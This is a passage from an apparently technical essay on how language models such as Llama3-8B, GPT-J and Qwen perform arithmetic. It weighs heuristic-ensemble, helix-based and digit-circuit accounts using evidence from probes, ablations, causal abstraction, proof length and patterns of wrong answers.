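| Conceptual | To connect different descriptions of the same thing | One feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages |
| State of the world | Facts, and how they change | Which player owns each square in Othello |
| Principled | A compact circuit that replaces many separate facts | Modular addition by rotation |

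A network that has a higher mechanism does not always use it. Beckmann and Queloz cite research on syllogisms in which a model had a circuit for logical form, but was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations". Other mechanisms that responded to the content outweighed the logical one. Othello-GPT also seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler heuristics are then good enough.

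This makes the original question less useful for a whole model. Llama3-8B may use both heuristics and an algorithm for addition, so finding evidence of one, such as a helix for the algorithm, doesn't rule out the other. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one cannot tell from even broad success on a task whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow heuristics. They consider this a reason to trust such models less than people, who can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations.

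But the hierarchy does not settle how to classify a particular group of neurons. Beckmann and Queloz cite largely the same arithmetic studies, including the work on helices and the bag of heuristics, first as signs that real language models have circuits like the one for modular addition, in support of principled understanding, and later as an example of many independent heuristics, or a "bag of tricks". They even describe the five frequencies in the modular-addition circuit as a glimpse of the same parallel processing. The trigonometric and ensemble accounts differ on whether these frequencies are five mechanisms or one mechanism with five parts.

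### Can a vague category be useful?

Even if the difference is only one of degree, "heuristic ensemble" can still be a useful label, because many useful categories have no sharp boundary. No exact number of trees makes a forest, yet fire spreads differently through a forest than through a few scattered trees. Beckmann and Queloz similarly argue that the distinction between knowing what a word means and knowing a fact about the world may not be clear-cut, but that both sides of that debate accept it as significant.

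The category also helps predict what happens when researchers damage a network. Removing a rule from an ensemble should weaken the network's answers to many of the sums that fit the rule, without making them all wrong. Nikankin and colleagues found this pattern for most of their rules, and the prediction did not require an exact boundary between ensembles and tables. If a network's rules are narrower, the losses should be concentrated on fewer sums. The graded measure in the curvature study was useful in the same way, since it tracked how much performance fell on each task.

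Vagueness becomes a problem if researchers can move the boundary after they see the results, because the category then fits every outcome, like the broad thesis in *The Heuristics Hypothesis*. To avoid this, they have to choose a measure and use it to place the network before they run the test. They could record how many sums each rule is used for, or how often one rule depends on another's output. Such measurements matter most for cases like Llama3-8B's arithmetic, which seems to lie somewhere in the middle, where the label alone predicts the least.

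## What evidence from inside the network can establish

The rival accounts of Llama3-8B's arithmetic differ more in how they interpret the measurements than in the measurements themselves. Probes, ablations and labels have each supported more than one account, so we need to know what each kind of evidence can rule out.

### Do the heuristic neurons compute the answer?

Suppose a model has worked out by layer 19 that 226 − 68 is 158, and a neuron in layer 24 activates because the answer lies between 150 and 180. This neuron helps turn the answer into token logits, a step called readout, but plays no part in the subtraction. A neuron that computed the same range directly from 226 and 68 would have the same activation grid. If most heuristic neurons help only with readout, the ensemble describes just the end of the calculation, and the earlier part could be an algorithm.

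In Llama3-8B, much of the work of combining the two numbers seems to happen in layers 16 to 19. The main attention head for the second number copies it to the equals sign in layer 15, and the main head for the first number copies that number there in layer 16. The MLP in layer 16 is therefore the first to receive both numbers from these heads, though other heads may bring some information earlier. Probes by Nikankin and colleagues find the answer with high accuracy from layer 16 onwards. Those by Naganna and colleagues pass 50 per cent accuracy only at layer 19 and reach their best, 92 per cent for sums in symbols, at layer 29.

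Nikankin and colleagues selected 3,200 neurons for each operation, in equal numbers from the sixteen layers from 16 onwards, so three-quarters of them are in layers after 19. The team chose the layers where a probe can find the answer, which also brings in any neurons that only read the answer.

For GPT-J, the same method gave the eleven layers from 17 to 27. Kantamneni and Tegmark place the start of readout at layer 19, which would put nine of those layers in the readout stage. In their fitted formulas, the important neurons' inputs depend mainly on the two separate numbers up to layer 18, and mainly on the sum from layer 19. These results are for numbers below 100, and the layers might divide differently for larger numbers.

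A linear probe can find the right answer before an ensemble has combined its heuristics' votes, because the probe can combine them itself. It gives each possible answer a weighted total of the evidence in the running state. If the state contained only "between 150 and 180", "between 140 and 160" and "ends in 8", the probe could add these up and pick 158 before any part of the model had done so. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model has finished the calculation.

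The knockout experiments can't settle the question either, because removing neurons that read out answers from 150 to 180 would lower accuracy on exactly the sums with those answers.

A better test would change the represented answer while leaving the operands alone. In GPT-J, one could run 26 + 32 and, just before layer 20, replace the helix for 58 with the helix for 83. A later neuron that responds to results in the fifties should become inactive if it reads the sum, and stay active if it works from 26 and 32. Repeating this for every heuristic neuron would show how many in each layer compute the answer and how many read it out. The test works only if the helices for the operands and the sum lie in directions separate enough that replacing the sum leaves the operands intact.

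### Copying the answer along with the activations

The same problem affects the experiment in which Naganna and colleagues repaired failed sums with activations from successful runs. A neuron's direct contribution to a logit is proportional to its activation, so copying the activations also copies the neurons' direct support for 158. The failed run could then give the right answer without doing any more arithmetic, even if it had originally used a different circuit.

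The study's mismatched control, which copies activations from a run on different numbers, can show whether the activations carry a particular answer. Copying activations from only some of the neurons could show more. Suppose the model fails on "226 − 68 =" in symbols but correctly solves 286 − 41 = 245 in code. We can copy the activations of all the shared neurons from the code run into the symbol run, and then, in a separate run, copy only those of the early ones that follow rules about the first number.

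| Neurons copied | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All shared neurons | 158 | They only put the model in a better state for arithmetic |
| All shared neurons | 245 | They carry the other sum's answer, or both of its numbers |
| Early first-number neurons | 218 | They carry 286, and the model subtracts its own 68 |
| Early first-number neurons | 245 | They already carry the other sum's answer |

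The answer 218 would be especially informative because it is not the answer to either problem, so the model could hardly give it without subtracting after the activations were copied. If the answer did not change in the second run, we would learn little, because the running state also contains the original first number and might outweigh the copied activations.

### What ablation can prove

If accuracy on certain sums falls when researchers ablate a group of neurons, and falls much less when they ablate random ones, the model depends on that group for those sums. This doesn't establish how the neurons are organized, because damaging an orderly algorithm could lower accuracy in much the same way as damaging a set of separate rules.

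The network has ten neurons, numbered from 0 to 9, and finds the last digit of a sum *s*. Neuron *j* responds most strongly when *s* ends in *j*, and its output vector follows a cosine that peaks at the same digit. Together they give each possible last digit *c* the logit

$$\sum_{j=0}^{9} \max\left(0, \cos\frac{2\pi(s-j)}{10}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi(c-j)}{10} = 2.5\cos\frac{2\pi(s-c)}{10}$$

The right-hand side is a single wave, as in the Clock algorithm. But the matching procedure would label neuron 8 "result ends in 8", like the cosine neuron in the earlier example. Removing this neuron changes how far the right digit leads the best wrong one:

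| Sum ends in | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 7 or 9 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 6 or 0 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The lead shrinks by 0.19 for sums that end in 8 and by an average of 0.13 for the others. Nikankin and colleagues took a similar difference as evidence for their rules, but they measured accuracy rather than the lead, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

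Removing neuron 8 does the most harm to sums ending in 7 and 9, because a cosine is nearly flat at its peak and steeper further away. The neuron supports 9 almost as much as 8, so removing it reduces 8's lead only slightly. But it supports 9 much more than 0, which helps the network choose 9 when 9 is right. Removing a neuron that responded only to sums ending in 8 would not affect sums ending in 7 and 9. Breaking down the knockout results by last digit, instead of averaging them, could therefore help distinguish a neuron that implements a rule from one that forms part of a wave.

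### Testing the classifier on a known algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues found rules and no algorithm, but the categories they chose for their classifier did not include a wave or a carry. The classifier could only give a neuron one or more rule labels or leave it unlabelled. It labelled 91 per cent of neurons, so that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share it would label in a network that runs an algorithm.

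A suitable control, still missing, would apply the method to a network that adds ordinary numbers up to 300 with the Clock algorithm. Researchers would do best to build this network by hand, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that trained networks use the Clock at all. They could also build one network that uses irregular range and residue rules and another that looks up each sum. All three should have similar numbers of neurons and enough noise to match Llama3-8B's accuracy. The researchers would then test each network with the same list of rules, threshold of 0.6 and knockouts.

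Some of the result can be estimated in advance. If each neuron in the Clock network followed a single noiseless wave, nearly all those with periods of 2, 5 or 10 would get a label, except where the wave peaks almost exactly halfway between two numbers. A neuron with period 100 is strongest on ten consecutive results in every hundred, and it gets a digit label if at least six of those ten share a tens digit. That would happen for 70 to 90 per cent of such neurons, depending on how many borderline cases qualify. Real neurons often mix several waves, so the true figure could be lower. But the Clock network might come close to 91 per cent, and then the figure for Llama3-8B would not be evidence against the Clock.

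The kinds of label would be more useful than the total number. Among the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in all three forms of a sum, those for addition in symbols had 808 labels for digit patterns in the result, 596 for remainders and 387 for ranges. Waves with the helix's periods would produce many digit patterns, as well as remainders on division by 2 and 5, but they should rarely produce a single range or a remainder on division by 11. If the Clock network seldom got labels for single ranges or remainders on division by 11 by accident, those labels would be good evidence that Llama3-8B has something other than the Clock.

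To interpret a failed search for an algorithm, researchers need to know whether the search can find that algorithm when it is present. For example, if a search for a carry signal reliably finds one in networks built to carry, its failure in Llama is evidence that Llama doesn't carry in that way. Without this check, the search may have failed because it can't detect carries.

### One network with thousands of explanations

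Even a successful search may not settle the dispute, because several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this with networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. The first starts with a circuit and then interprets its parts, as Nikankin and colleagues did. It yielded 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the helix. It yielded 159 perfect matches for the two algorithms tested, with at least one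 for each.

One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, has a value of 0, 1 or 2. If we count only 2 as "on", the neuron detects that both inputs are 1. If we also count 1 as "on", it detects that at least one of them is 1. Both descriptions fit every pair of inputs, and which one applies depends on the cutoff we choose.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training the network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, which gives some reason to hope that a language model's many tasks limit the possible explanations. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

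The difficulty is probably smaller for arithmetic than these numbers suggest. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so two explanations can disagree on few cases. An explanation of addition with operands up to 300 must fit 90,601 problems, each with hundreds of possible answers. Méloux and colleagues agree that the result may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why.

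Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way. The ensemble describes single neurons and the helix describes the running state, so they could both be correct. If we want to predict or control the model, we can use whichever works better. If we want to know whether the neurons follow a common scheme, we still need to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, because a very different explanation might need only one more component.

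### How much freedom an explanation should have

Causal abstraction is a formal way to test whether a network implements an algorithm. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied it to a small language model, GPT-2, that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose the model adds the first two numbers and then the third. For 2 + 3 + 4, its intermediate total is 5. If we replace that 5 with 6, the intermediate total from 5 + 1 + 7, the answer should become 10. The test finds the part of the network that is supposed to hold the total, makes the same replacement there, and checks whether the network answers 10. The share of these swaps that give the expected answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

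In GPT-2, the three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and the whole sum was complete by layer 11. No simple description fitted the layers between well, but one that added the first two numbers first fitted better than those with other orders, probably because the model processes text from left to right. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the same layer holds different quantities for different inputs, and proposed combining several algorithms, each for some of the inputs. Inputs that fit none of the algorithms can be left unexplained, so the explanation covers fewer inputs but is more accurate on those it covers.

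Llama3-8B could use waves for some sums and separate rules for others. But if researchers can choose a different algorithm for each sum after seeing the results, they can fit almost any result, and the explanation itself becomes a lookup table. It would be safer to fix the division in advance, for example between sums below 100 and larger ones, and test it on new sums.

Researchers also have freedom in choosing where to look for an algorithm's quantities. The intermediate total might be spread over many neurons, so they first apply a function, called an alignment map, that rearranges the network's activations. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof requires fairly mild conditions, including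 that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can produce every possible output.

An unrestricted map can carry out the algorithm itself. It can recover the whole input from the network's internal state, calculate what the algorithm would do after a swap, and produce a state that makes the network give that answer. With such a map, one could "find" column addition in Llama3-8B whatever method the model uses.

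The proof shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. Their main test on language models used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Complex maps gave 100 per cent interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to that only on a fully trained model. Simpler non-linear maps also began to work as the language model was trained further, so reporting how complex a map has to be, and not only whether one works, may be informative.

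Restricting the search to linear maps avoids this result but assumes that the network stores information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model realizing a causal variable non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues count the helix as evidence for non-linear storage. The disagreement may be partly about terms, since the helix places numbers around a circle but the sine and cosine of each position lie along ordinary directions. The helix leaves much less freedom than an unrestricted map, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed its nine components and fitted only their positions in the running state. A more flexible search can mislead, as with the carry signal in *Parasite Features*, which passed the swap test although the model barely needed it.

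### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks use the same method without first saying what it is. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its method intact. They then check whether a variant's internal states are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set of states into the other more accurately. Each of *n* rounds makes two such comparisons, one for each network. If *s* is the number of times the variant is at least as close to its own original, the score is

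$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the networks use the same method, a variant should be closer to its own original about half the time, so *s* is close to *n* and the score is close to 1. If every variant is closer to its own original, *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

To check the score, Sun and Toneva built transformers by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list first, and two counted the numbers. Across 100 variants of each method, pairs of networks that used the same method scored high. Different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting methods, so the score can also detect that two different methods are related.

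Sun and Toneva then compared pretrained models on sentences like the one about the mango. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and they could not fully explain why.

For arithmetic, one could compare Llama3-8B with the hand-built Clock, ensemble and lookup networks from the proposed control. A high similarity score with only one of them would be better evidence than a set of neuron labels, because nobody would have to decide what each neuron does. The comparison should focus on the layers where the model combines the two numbers, because in later layers an ensemble and a Clock might both represent the sum on a helix, and a linear comparison could then fail to distinguish them.

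### How short a proof can be

Another approach judges an explanation by how much it shortens a proof that the network works. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used this measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues used it in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*. We can always prove a network's accuracy on a finite task by running it on every input, but this requires no understanding of the network. An explanation that captures how the network works should let us check many inputs at once.

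We can check a network that adds modulo 97 by running it on all 9,409 pairs of numbers and comparing the 97 logits for each. If the network follows the Clock formula exactly, the right answer's lead over a wrong one depends only on the difference between them modulo 97, so 96 comparisons cover every sum. A real network only approximates the formula, but if we can prove that each of its logits differs from the formula's by less than half the smallest lead, every answer must still be right.

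Proving this without running every sum is the hard part. Yip and colleagues studied the Pizza networks whose MLPs approximate an integral. Treating such an MLP as a black box means checking its output case by case, but a limit on the approximation's error can cover many inputs at once.

The three kinds of solution need proofs of different lengths. A network with a separate entry for every sum needs a separate check for each. For a heuristic ensemble, one could check each rule and then prove that their votes always favour the right answer. For example, if a rule for the last digit depends only on the last digits of the operands, checking it takes only 100 pairs. A single proof could cover all the rules that share a formula.

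The measure is also demanding, because a proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Nikankin and colleagues can label a neuron even if up to 40 per cent of its strongest sums don't fit the rule. With hundreds of such neurons, the worst-case errors could easily exceed the right answer's lead over other answers, and the proof would guarantee nothing. The helix account has a similar gap, since its fitted formulas preserved only about 75 per cent of the important neurons' performance.

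A short proof with a strong guarantee would show that much of the network's behaviour follows from a compact description. Another description might allow an equally short proof, so the result wouldn't show that the first is the only one. If researchers found only long proofs for Llama3-8B, that would be consistent with either an irregular ensemble or an algorithm that nobody had yet described well enough.

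## What errors and behaviour on new inputs can establish

The rival accounts also predict different errors, both in which sums a model gets wrong and in what wrong answers it gives. Researchers can check these predictions without examining the network's internals, though many errors fit several accounts.

| Account | Typical wrong answer | As numbers grow |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Unrelated to the right answer, while neighbouring sums can still be right | Every sum without an entry fails |
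| Heuristic ensemble | A number that fits most of the same rules | Answers go wrong where the range rules run out, though residue rules may still give the last digit |
| Trigonometric algorithm | A number at a similar angle on most of the circles | The last two digits stay right, but the hundreds may not |
| Digit-by-digit circuits | One digit wrong, often by 1 after a carry error | Errors become more common with more columns and longer chains of carries |

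### Wrong by exactly ten

An algorithm, a set of heuristics and a lookup table could all produce the same error. Suppose a model answers 85 to 36 + 59. It might have used column addition and forgotten to carry the 1. It might instead have found that the sum ends in 5 and estimated its size as 89 rather than 92, because its range rules around 90 are weak. The closest number to 89 that ends in 5 is 85. Or it might have used a lookup table and retrieved the entry for 36 + 49, because the network represents 49 and 59 so similarly.

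A trigonometric algorithm is especially prone to it. If the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all have equal weight, the cosines for each possible answer add up as follows:

| Distance from the right answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 3.81 |
| 20 | 3.31 |
| 100 | 4.00 |

Three of the four circles do not separate 85 from 95, and the circle with period 100 separates them only slightly, so a little noise is enough to cause an error of 10. No circle separates answers that are 100 apart, so only the straight-line part of the helix can distinguish them.

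GPT-J makes this kind of error. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when it gave a wrong number for a sum of two numbers below 100, the answer was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. They then tested whether missed carries caused the answers that were 10 too low. A missed carry can happen only when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs. If missed carries were the cause, nearly all of those sums should have had such a pair. But these pairs were not significantly more common in those sums than among the other errors, which is good evidence against missed carries as the main cause.

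Kantamneni and Tegmark instead attribute the errors to the readout. GPT-J's final logits rise and fall with a period that is most often 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also tend to decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. This explanation is plausible but doesn't require a helix. A set of residue rules such as "ends in 5" would also raise the logits of 85, 95 and 105 together.

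Looking at where errors occur could help separate the remaining explanations. A weak wave with period 100 should cause errors of 10 across all results, whereas a gap in the range rules should concentrate them around particular results, whichever operands produce those results. Rarer errors, such as those of 9 and 11, could be more informative. On the helix, answers 9 and 11 away from the right one score almost the same, 0.96 and 0.89. If the neurons in Llama3-8B that respond to remainders on division by 11 really affect the answer, errors of 11 should be clearly more common than errors of 9. Neither a carry nor any of the helix's four circles would produce that difference.

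### Looking one column ahead

Some models write their answers one digit at a time, starting on the left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, such a model has to know whether a carry will arrive from columns it has not yet written. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one column ahead. If *t* is the sum of the digits in the next column and *c* is the largest carry that could enter that column, the model picks at random between

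$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{and}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so both expressions give 1 and the first digit is certain. For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Whether there is a carry now depends on the units, which the model ignores, so it has to guess between 3 and 4.

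The idea came from probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which use a separate token for each digit. When the models were about to write the first digit of a three-digit sum, probes could read that digit accurately and the tens digit less well. For the units digit, accuracy stayed below 24 per cent in every layer.

Baeumel and colleagues then wrote five sets of 100 addition problems with different patterns of carries. As they had predicted, the models had trouble with the first digit of the answer in just two sets, the ones where the tens digits add up to 9. In one of these a carry passes through the tens column, as in 246 + 155 = 401, and in the other there is no carry, as in 256 + 142 = 398. A model that only failed to pass carries through the tens column would get the second set right, so errors in both sets suggest that the model can't reliably determine whether to carry.

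This is stronger evidence than the match in overall accuracy that Baeumel and colleagues also report. They calculate that the heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time when adding two numbers, close to the observed 94.6 to 98.0 per cent. But the calculation treats the 19 possible digit sums, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. The most common sum is 9, which 10 of the 100 pairs of digits produce, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right only 95 per cent of the time. Three of the four observed figures are higher than that, so the models probably have some information about the units.

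The heuristic should fail more often when there are more numbers to add, because larger carries are possible. For four numbers, the paper's calculation gives a first-digit accuracy of 88 per cent, or 85 per cent if the digit sums are weighted by how often they occur. The accuracy of Mistral and Gemma followed the predicted decline fairly well for sums of up to eleven numbers, though it fell somewhat below the prediction for eight or more. The prediction depends heavily on the assumption that the heuristic guesses at random when the carry is uncertain. A model that also looked one column ahead, but allowed for how large the incoming carry usually is, would get about 95 per cent of first digits right with four numbers.

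Llama-3-8B produces three digits at once, so Baeumel and colleagues tested it on sums of six-digit numbers, whose answers take two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634, the carry that affects the first token starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. Accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply for such sums, but not when the carry started in the hundreds column. They had no matching set in which the hundreds digits added up to 9 without a carry from the tens, so Llama may always leave out the carry when those digits add up to 9, rather than guess.

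Although the paper calls this strategy a heuristic, it is a single short procedure that applies to every column, so it is not much like a heuristic ensemble. Its flaw is that the carry step uses too few columns. If the models use this procedure, their errors are evidence for a flawed algorithm. But the errors show only what information reaches the first digit, and a group of overlapping rules that used the same two columns would fail on the same sums.

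### Carries as a continuous quantity

A model might also keep track of the whole carry, but imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define a "carry potential" for each column by adding up everything to its right:

$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the right carry. For the hundreds column of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. On this account, the model estimates Φ with random noise and rounds the estimate down, so errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare when it is near 0.5 or 1.5.

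Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so earlier mistakes could not cause later ones. The error rate peaked near whole numbers as expected, and the best-fitting curve had an R² of 0.80 with a noise level of 0.05. The noise level rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern with a somewhat looser fit. In the column the team studied most closely, 93 per cent of the wrong digits were off by 1.

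The peaks alone don't rule out a one-column lookahead, because the sums that are ambiguous for a lookahead also have a carry potential near a whole number. But the two accounts disagree about particular sums. The following predictions for the first digit use the noise level from Qwen3-4B, so they only illustrate the contrast:

| Sum | Φ | Error rate with one-column lookahead | Error rate with noisy rounding |
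|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 149 + 259 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 149 + 249 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

The last sum is the most useful. Its tens digits add up to 8, so a model that looks one column ahead can rule out a carry into the hundreds, while a model that rounds a noisy estimate has to distinguish 0.98 from 1. Neither study sorted its errors this way, though the existing data from both would allow it.

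Wen and colleagues also averaged the network's final-layer states for each of two neighbouring digits on the same column sum, such as 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2, then pushed individual states in the direction from one average to the other. In the four cases they describe in detail, wrong answers flipped after a smaller push than right ones. This fits the idea that errors lie near a boundary, but any low-confidence answer should be easier to flip, whatever caused the low confidence. We would also expect a push from typical "4" states towards typical "5" states in the last layer to change a 4 to a 5.

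A further experiment is better evidence that carries are the weak point. The team trained probes to read the column sum and the carry from the network's state, then calculated each digit from the two, getting it right 86.7 per cent of the time. Replacing the probed column sum with the true one raised accuracy to 90.5 per cent, while replacing the probed carry raised it to 96.0 per cent.

Noisy rounding is an orderly procedure because it applies the same calculation to every column. But the estimate that the model rounds could come from a heuristic ensemble. Many overlapping rules about the size of the remaining digits, each slightly unreliable, would add up to a graded, noisy total. We can therefore learn more from the error curve about which quantity the model uses than about how the model computes it.

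### Errors in multiplication

If noisy rounding were a general feature of arithmetic in language models, it should also appear in multiplication, where each column adds up several products. *Close enough?* tested this in October 2026 on five models with roughly one to three billion parameters. The 16,991 problems ranged from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits, and included every pair of one- or two-digit numbers.

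The noisy-rounding curve fitted Qwen3.5-2B's errors on products of two-digit numbers worse than a flat line did (R² = −1.74). This doesn't refute the account for addition, because the carry potential stays below about 3 when adding three numbers but can reach 17 in 99 × 99, and the model might not add up the digit products column by column.

A different pattern appeared in the tens digit. When Qwen3.5-2B got that digit wrong, it nearly always replaced an even digit with another even one, or an odd digit with another odd one:

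| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

If wrong digits were random, about 44 per cent would have the right parity, because four of the nine possible wrong digits do. The figure for Qwen3.5-2B is based on 3,542 wrong digits, and a preference for even digits cannot explain it. The pattern also held on the harder task of multiplying two three-digit numbers. The model got only 26.5 per cent of those answers right, but 91 per cent of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

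The result rules out carry errors of 1 as the main cause of these mistakes, because a carry that is too large or too small by 1 changes an even digit to an odd one or the reverse. Such errors may matter more in the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, where 64 and 85 per cent of wrong digits were off by 1, though only the largest problems have digits there.

*Close enough?* links the parity pattern to research on Fourier features and the helix, in which a circle with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. A residue rule for division by 2 would have the same effect. The helix doesn't explain the pattern directly, because the parity of a whole number depends on its last digit, not its tens digit. The circle would have to represent the digit the model is about to write, and the study did not look inside the models to see whether it does.

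Qwen3.5-0.8B gets slightly more answers right than Qwen3.5-2B but preserves parity much less often. Two models with similar scores can therefore make quite different errors, and perhaps also calculate differently.

### What accuracy leaves open

A model that uses an algorithm can still make errors if its components are imprecise, and these errors build up over many steps, so errors alone do not show that a model lacks an algorithm. If each column of a sum has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, about 10 per cent of ten-column sums will contain a mistake. In the test by Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B got 86 per cent of its digits right but only 28 per cent of the full sums. Even a model that fails almost every time may contain an algorithm. The modular-addition networks trained on partly wrong answers nearly always failed until their weights were replaced with ideal waves.

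High accuracy is not decisive either, because a dense set of rules can cover everything a researcher tests. The remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 identify every whole number up to 1000, just as a complete list of patterns identifies every legal move on a finite board. A system that used these remainders would get a perfect score on results up to 1000. Above that it would fail in a recognizable way, because its rules could not distinguish numbers such as 158 and 1159, which leave the same three remainders.

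Accuracy on new inputs rules out a plain lookup table when there are too many possible inputs to store. There are almost 10³⁰ ordered sums of three ten-digit numbers, so Qwen3-4B cannot have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of them. But the table of digit pairs in the earlier example, a heuristic ensemble and an algorithm all work on new sums.

Testing a model on larger numbers often changes more than their size. Llama3-8B receives 999 as one token and 1159 as two, so a failure on 1159 might come from the new format rather than from missing rules. Staying within the single-token range would avoid this problem. Researchers labelled the heuristic neurons using operands up to 300, so they could test sums of two numbers between 300 and 499. If a neuron follows a wave with period 10 or 100, the formula fitted to the smaller sums already determines how active it should be on the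 larger ones. A label such as "result between 150 and 180" implies only that the neuron should be inactive on the larger sums, and other neurons would have to cover them.

A wave that failed this test would not completely refute the trigonometric account. A model could use separate waves for different ranges of numbers, and GPT-J does seem to represent three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. But each extra range would need its own description, which would make the algorithm look more like a collection of rules.

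### Gradual and sudden learning

A network might build up an ensemble rule by rule but discover an algorithm all at once. If so, the gradual growth of the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B is evidence for an ensemble, and the sudden improvement in grokking is evidence for an algorithm.

Neither inference is reliable. In the modular-addition networks that grok, the waves grow gradually while accuracy on new sums is still low, so accuracy can change suddenly even when the mechanism changes gradually. Conversely, if a network learns each of a hundred rules suddenly but at different times, its average accuracy will rise smoothly. An algorithm can also improve smoothly as the noise in its steps decreases.

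Wen and colleagues found signs of this last possibility in small transformers trained only to add. A copy saved before training had settled made most of its errors when the carry potential was near a whole number, and its internal states formed continuous bridges between neighbouring digits. In a fully trained copy, the states for each digit were more clearly separated. This suggests that noisy rounding can be a stage in training rather than a separate kind of solution. But the study compared only two copies, and the evidence for the separation comes mainly from two-dimensional maps of the states.

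The order in which neurons develop would be more informative than the speed. If one scheme generates all the rules for the last digit, the neurons for results ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on should tend to develop together, because the circle is incomplete without all of them. Separate rules could develop at any time, perhaps the most useful first. Nikankin and colleagues averaged the growth of the heuristics over all rule types and all four operations, so their curve can't be used to tell which happened. Even neurons that develop together might do so only because the same examples train them.

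### Predicting the mistakes

The best test would combine the internal measurements with the errors. Each account would have to predict the specific wrong answers a model gives on sums that weren't used to build the account. If the model gets 226 − 68 wrong, for example, the account should predict whether the model answers 148, 168 or something else.

Researchers would have to make the predictions from a simplified description of each neuron, not from its real activations on those sums. A transformer's output is always the sum of its components' contributions, so adding up the measured contributions would largely reproduce the model's answers, whatever method the model uses. In the ensemble version, a neuron labelled "result between 150 and 180" would have one fixed activation inside that range and another outside it. In the trigonometric version, the waves fitted to each neuron would determine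 its activation. For the digit circuits, researchers would first need an explicit description of how the model finds the carries.

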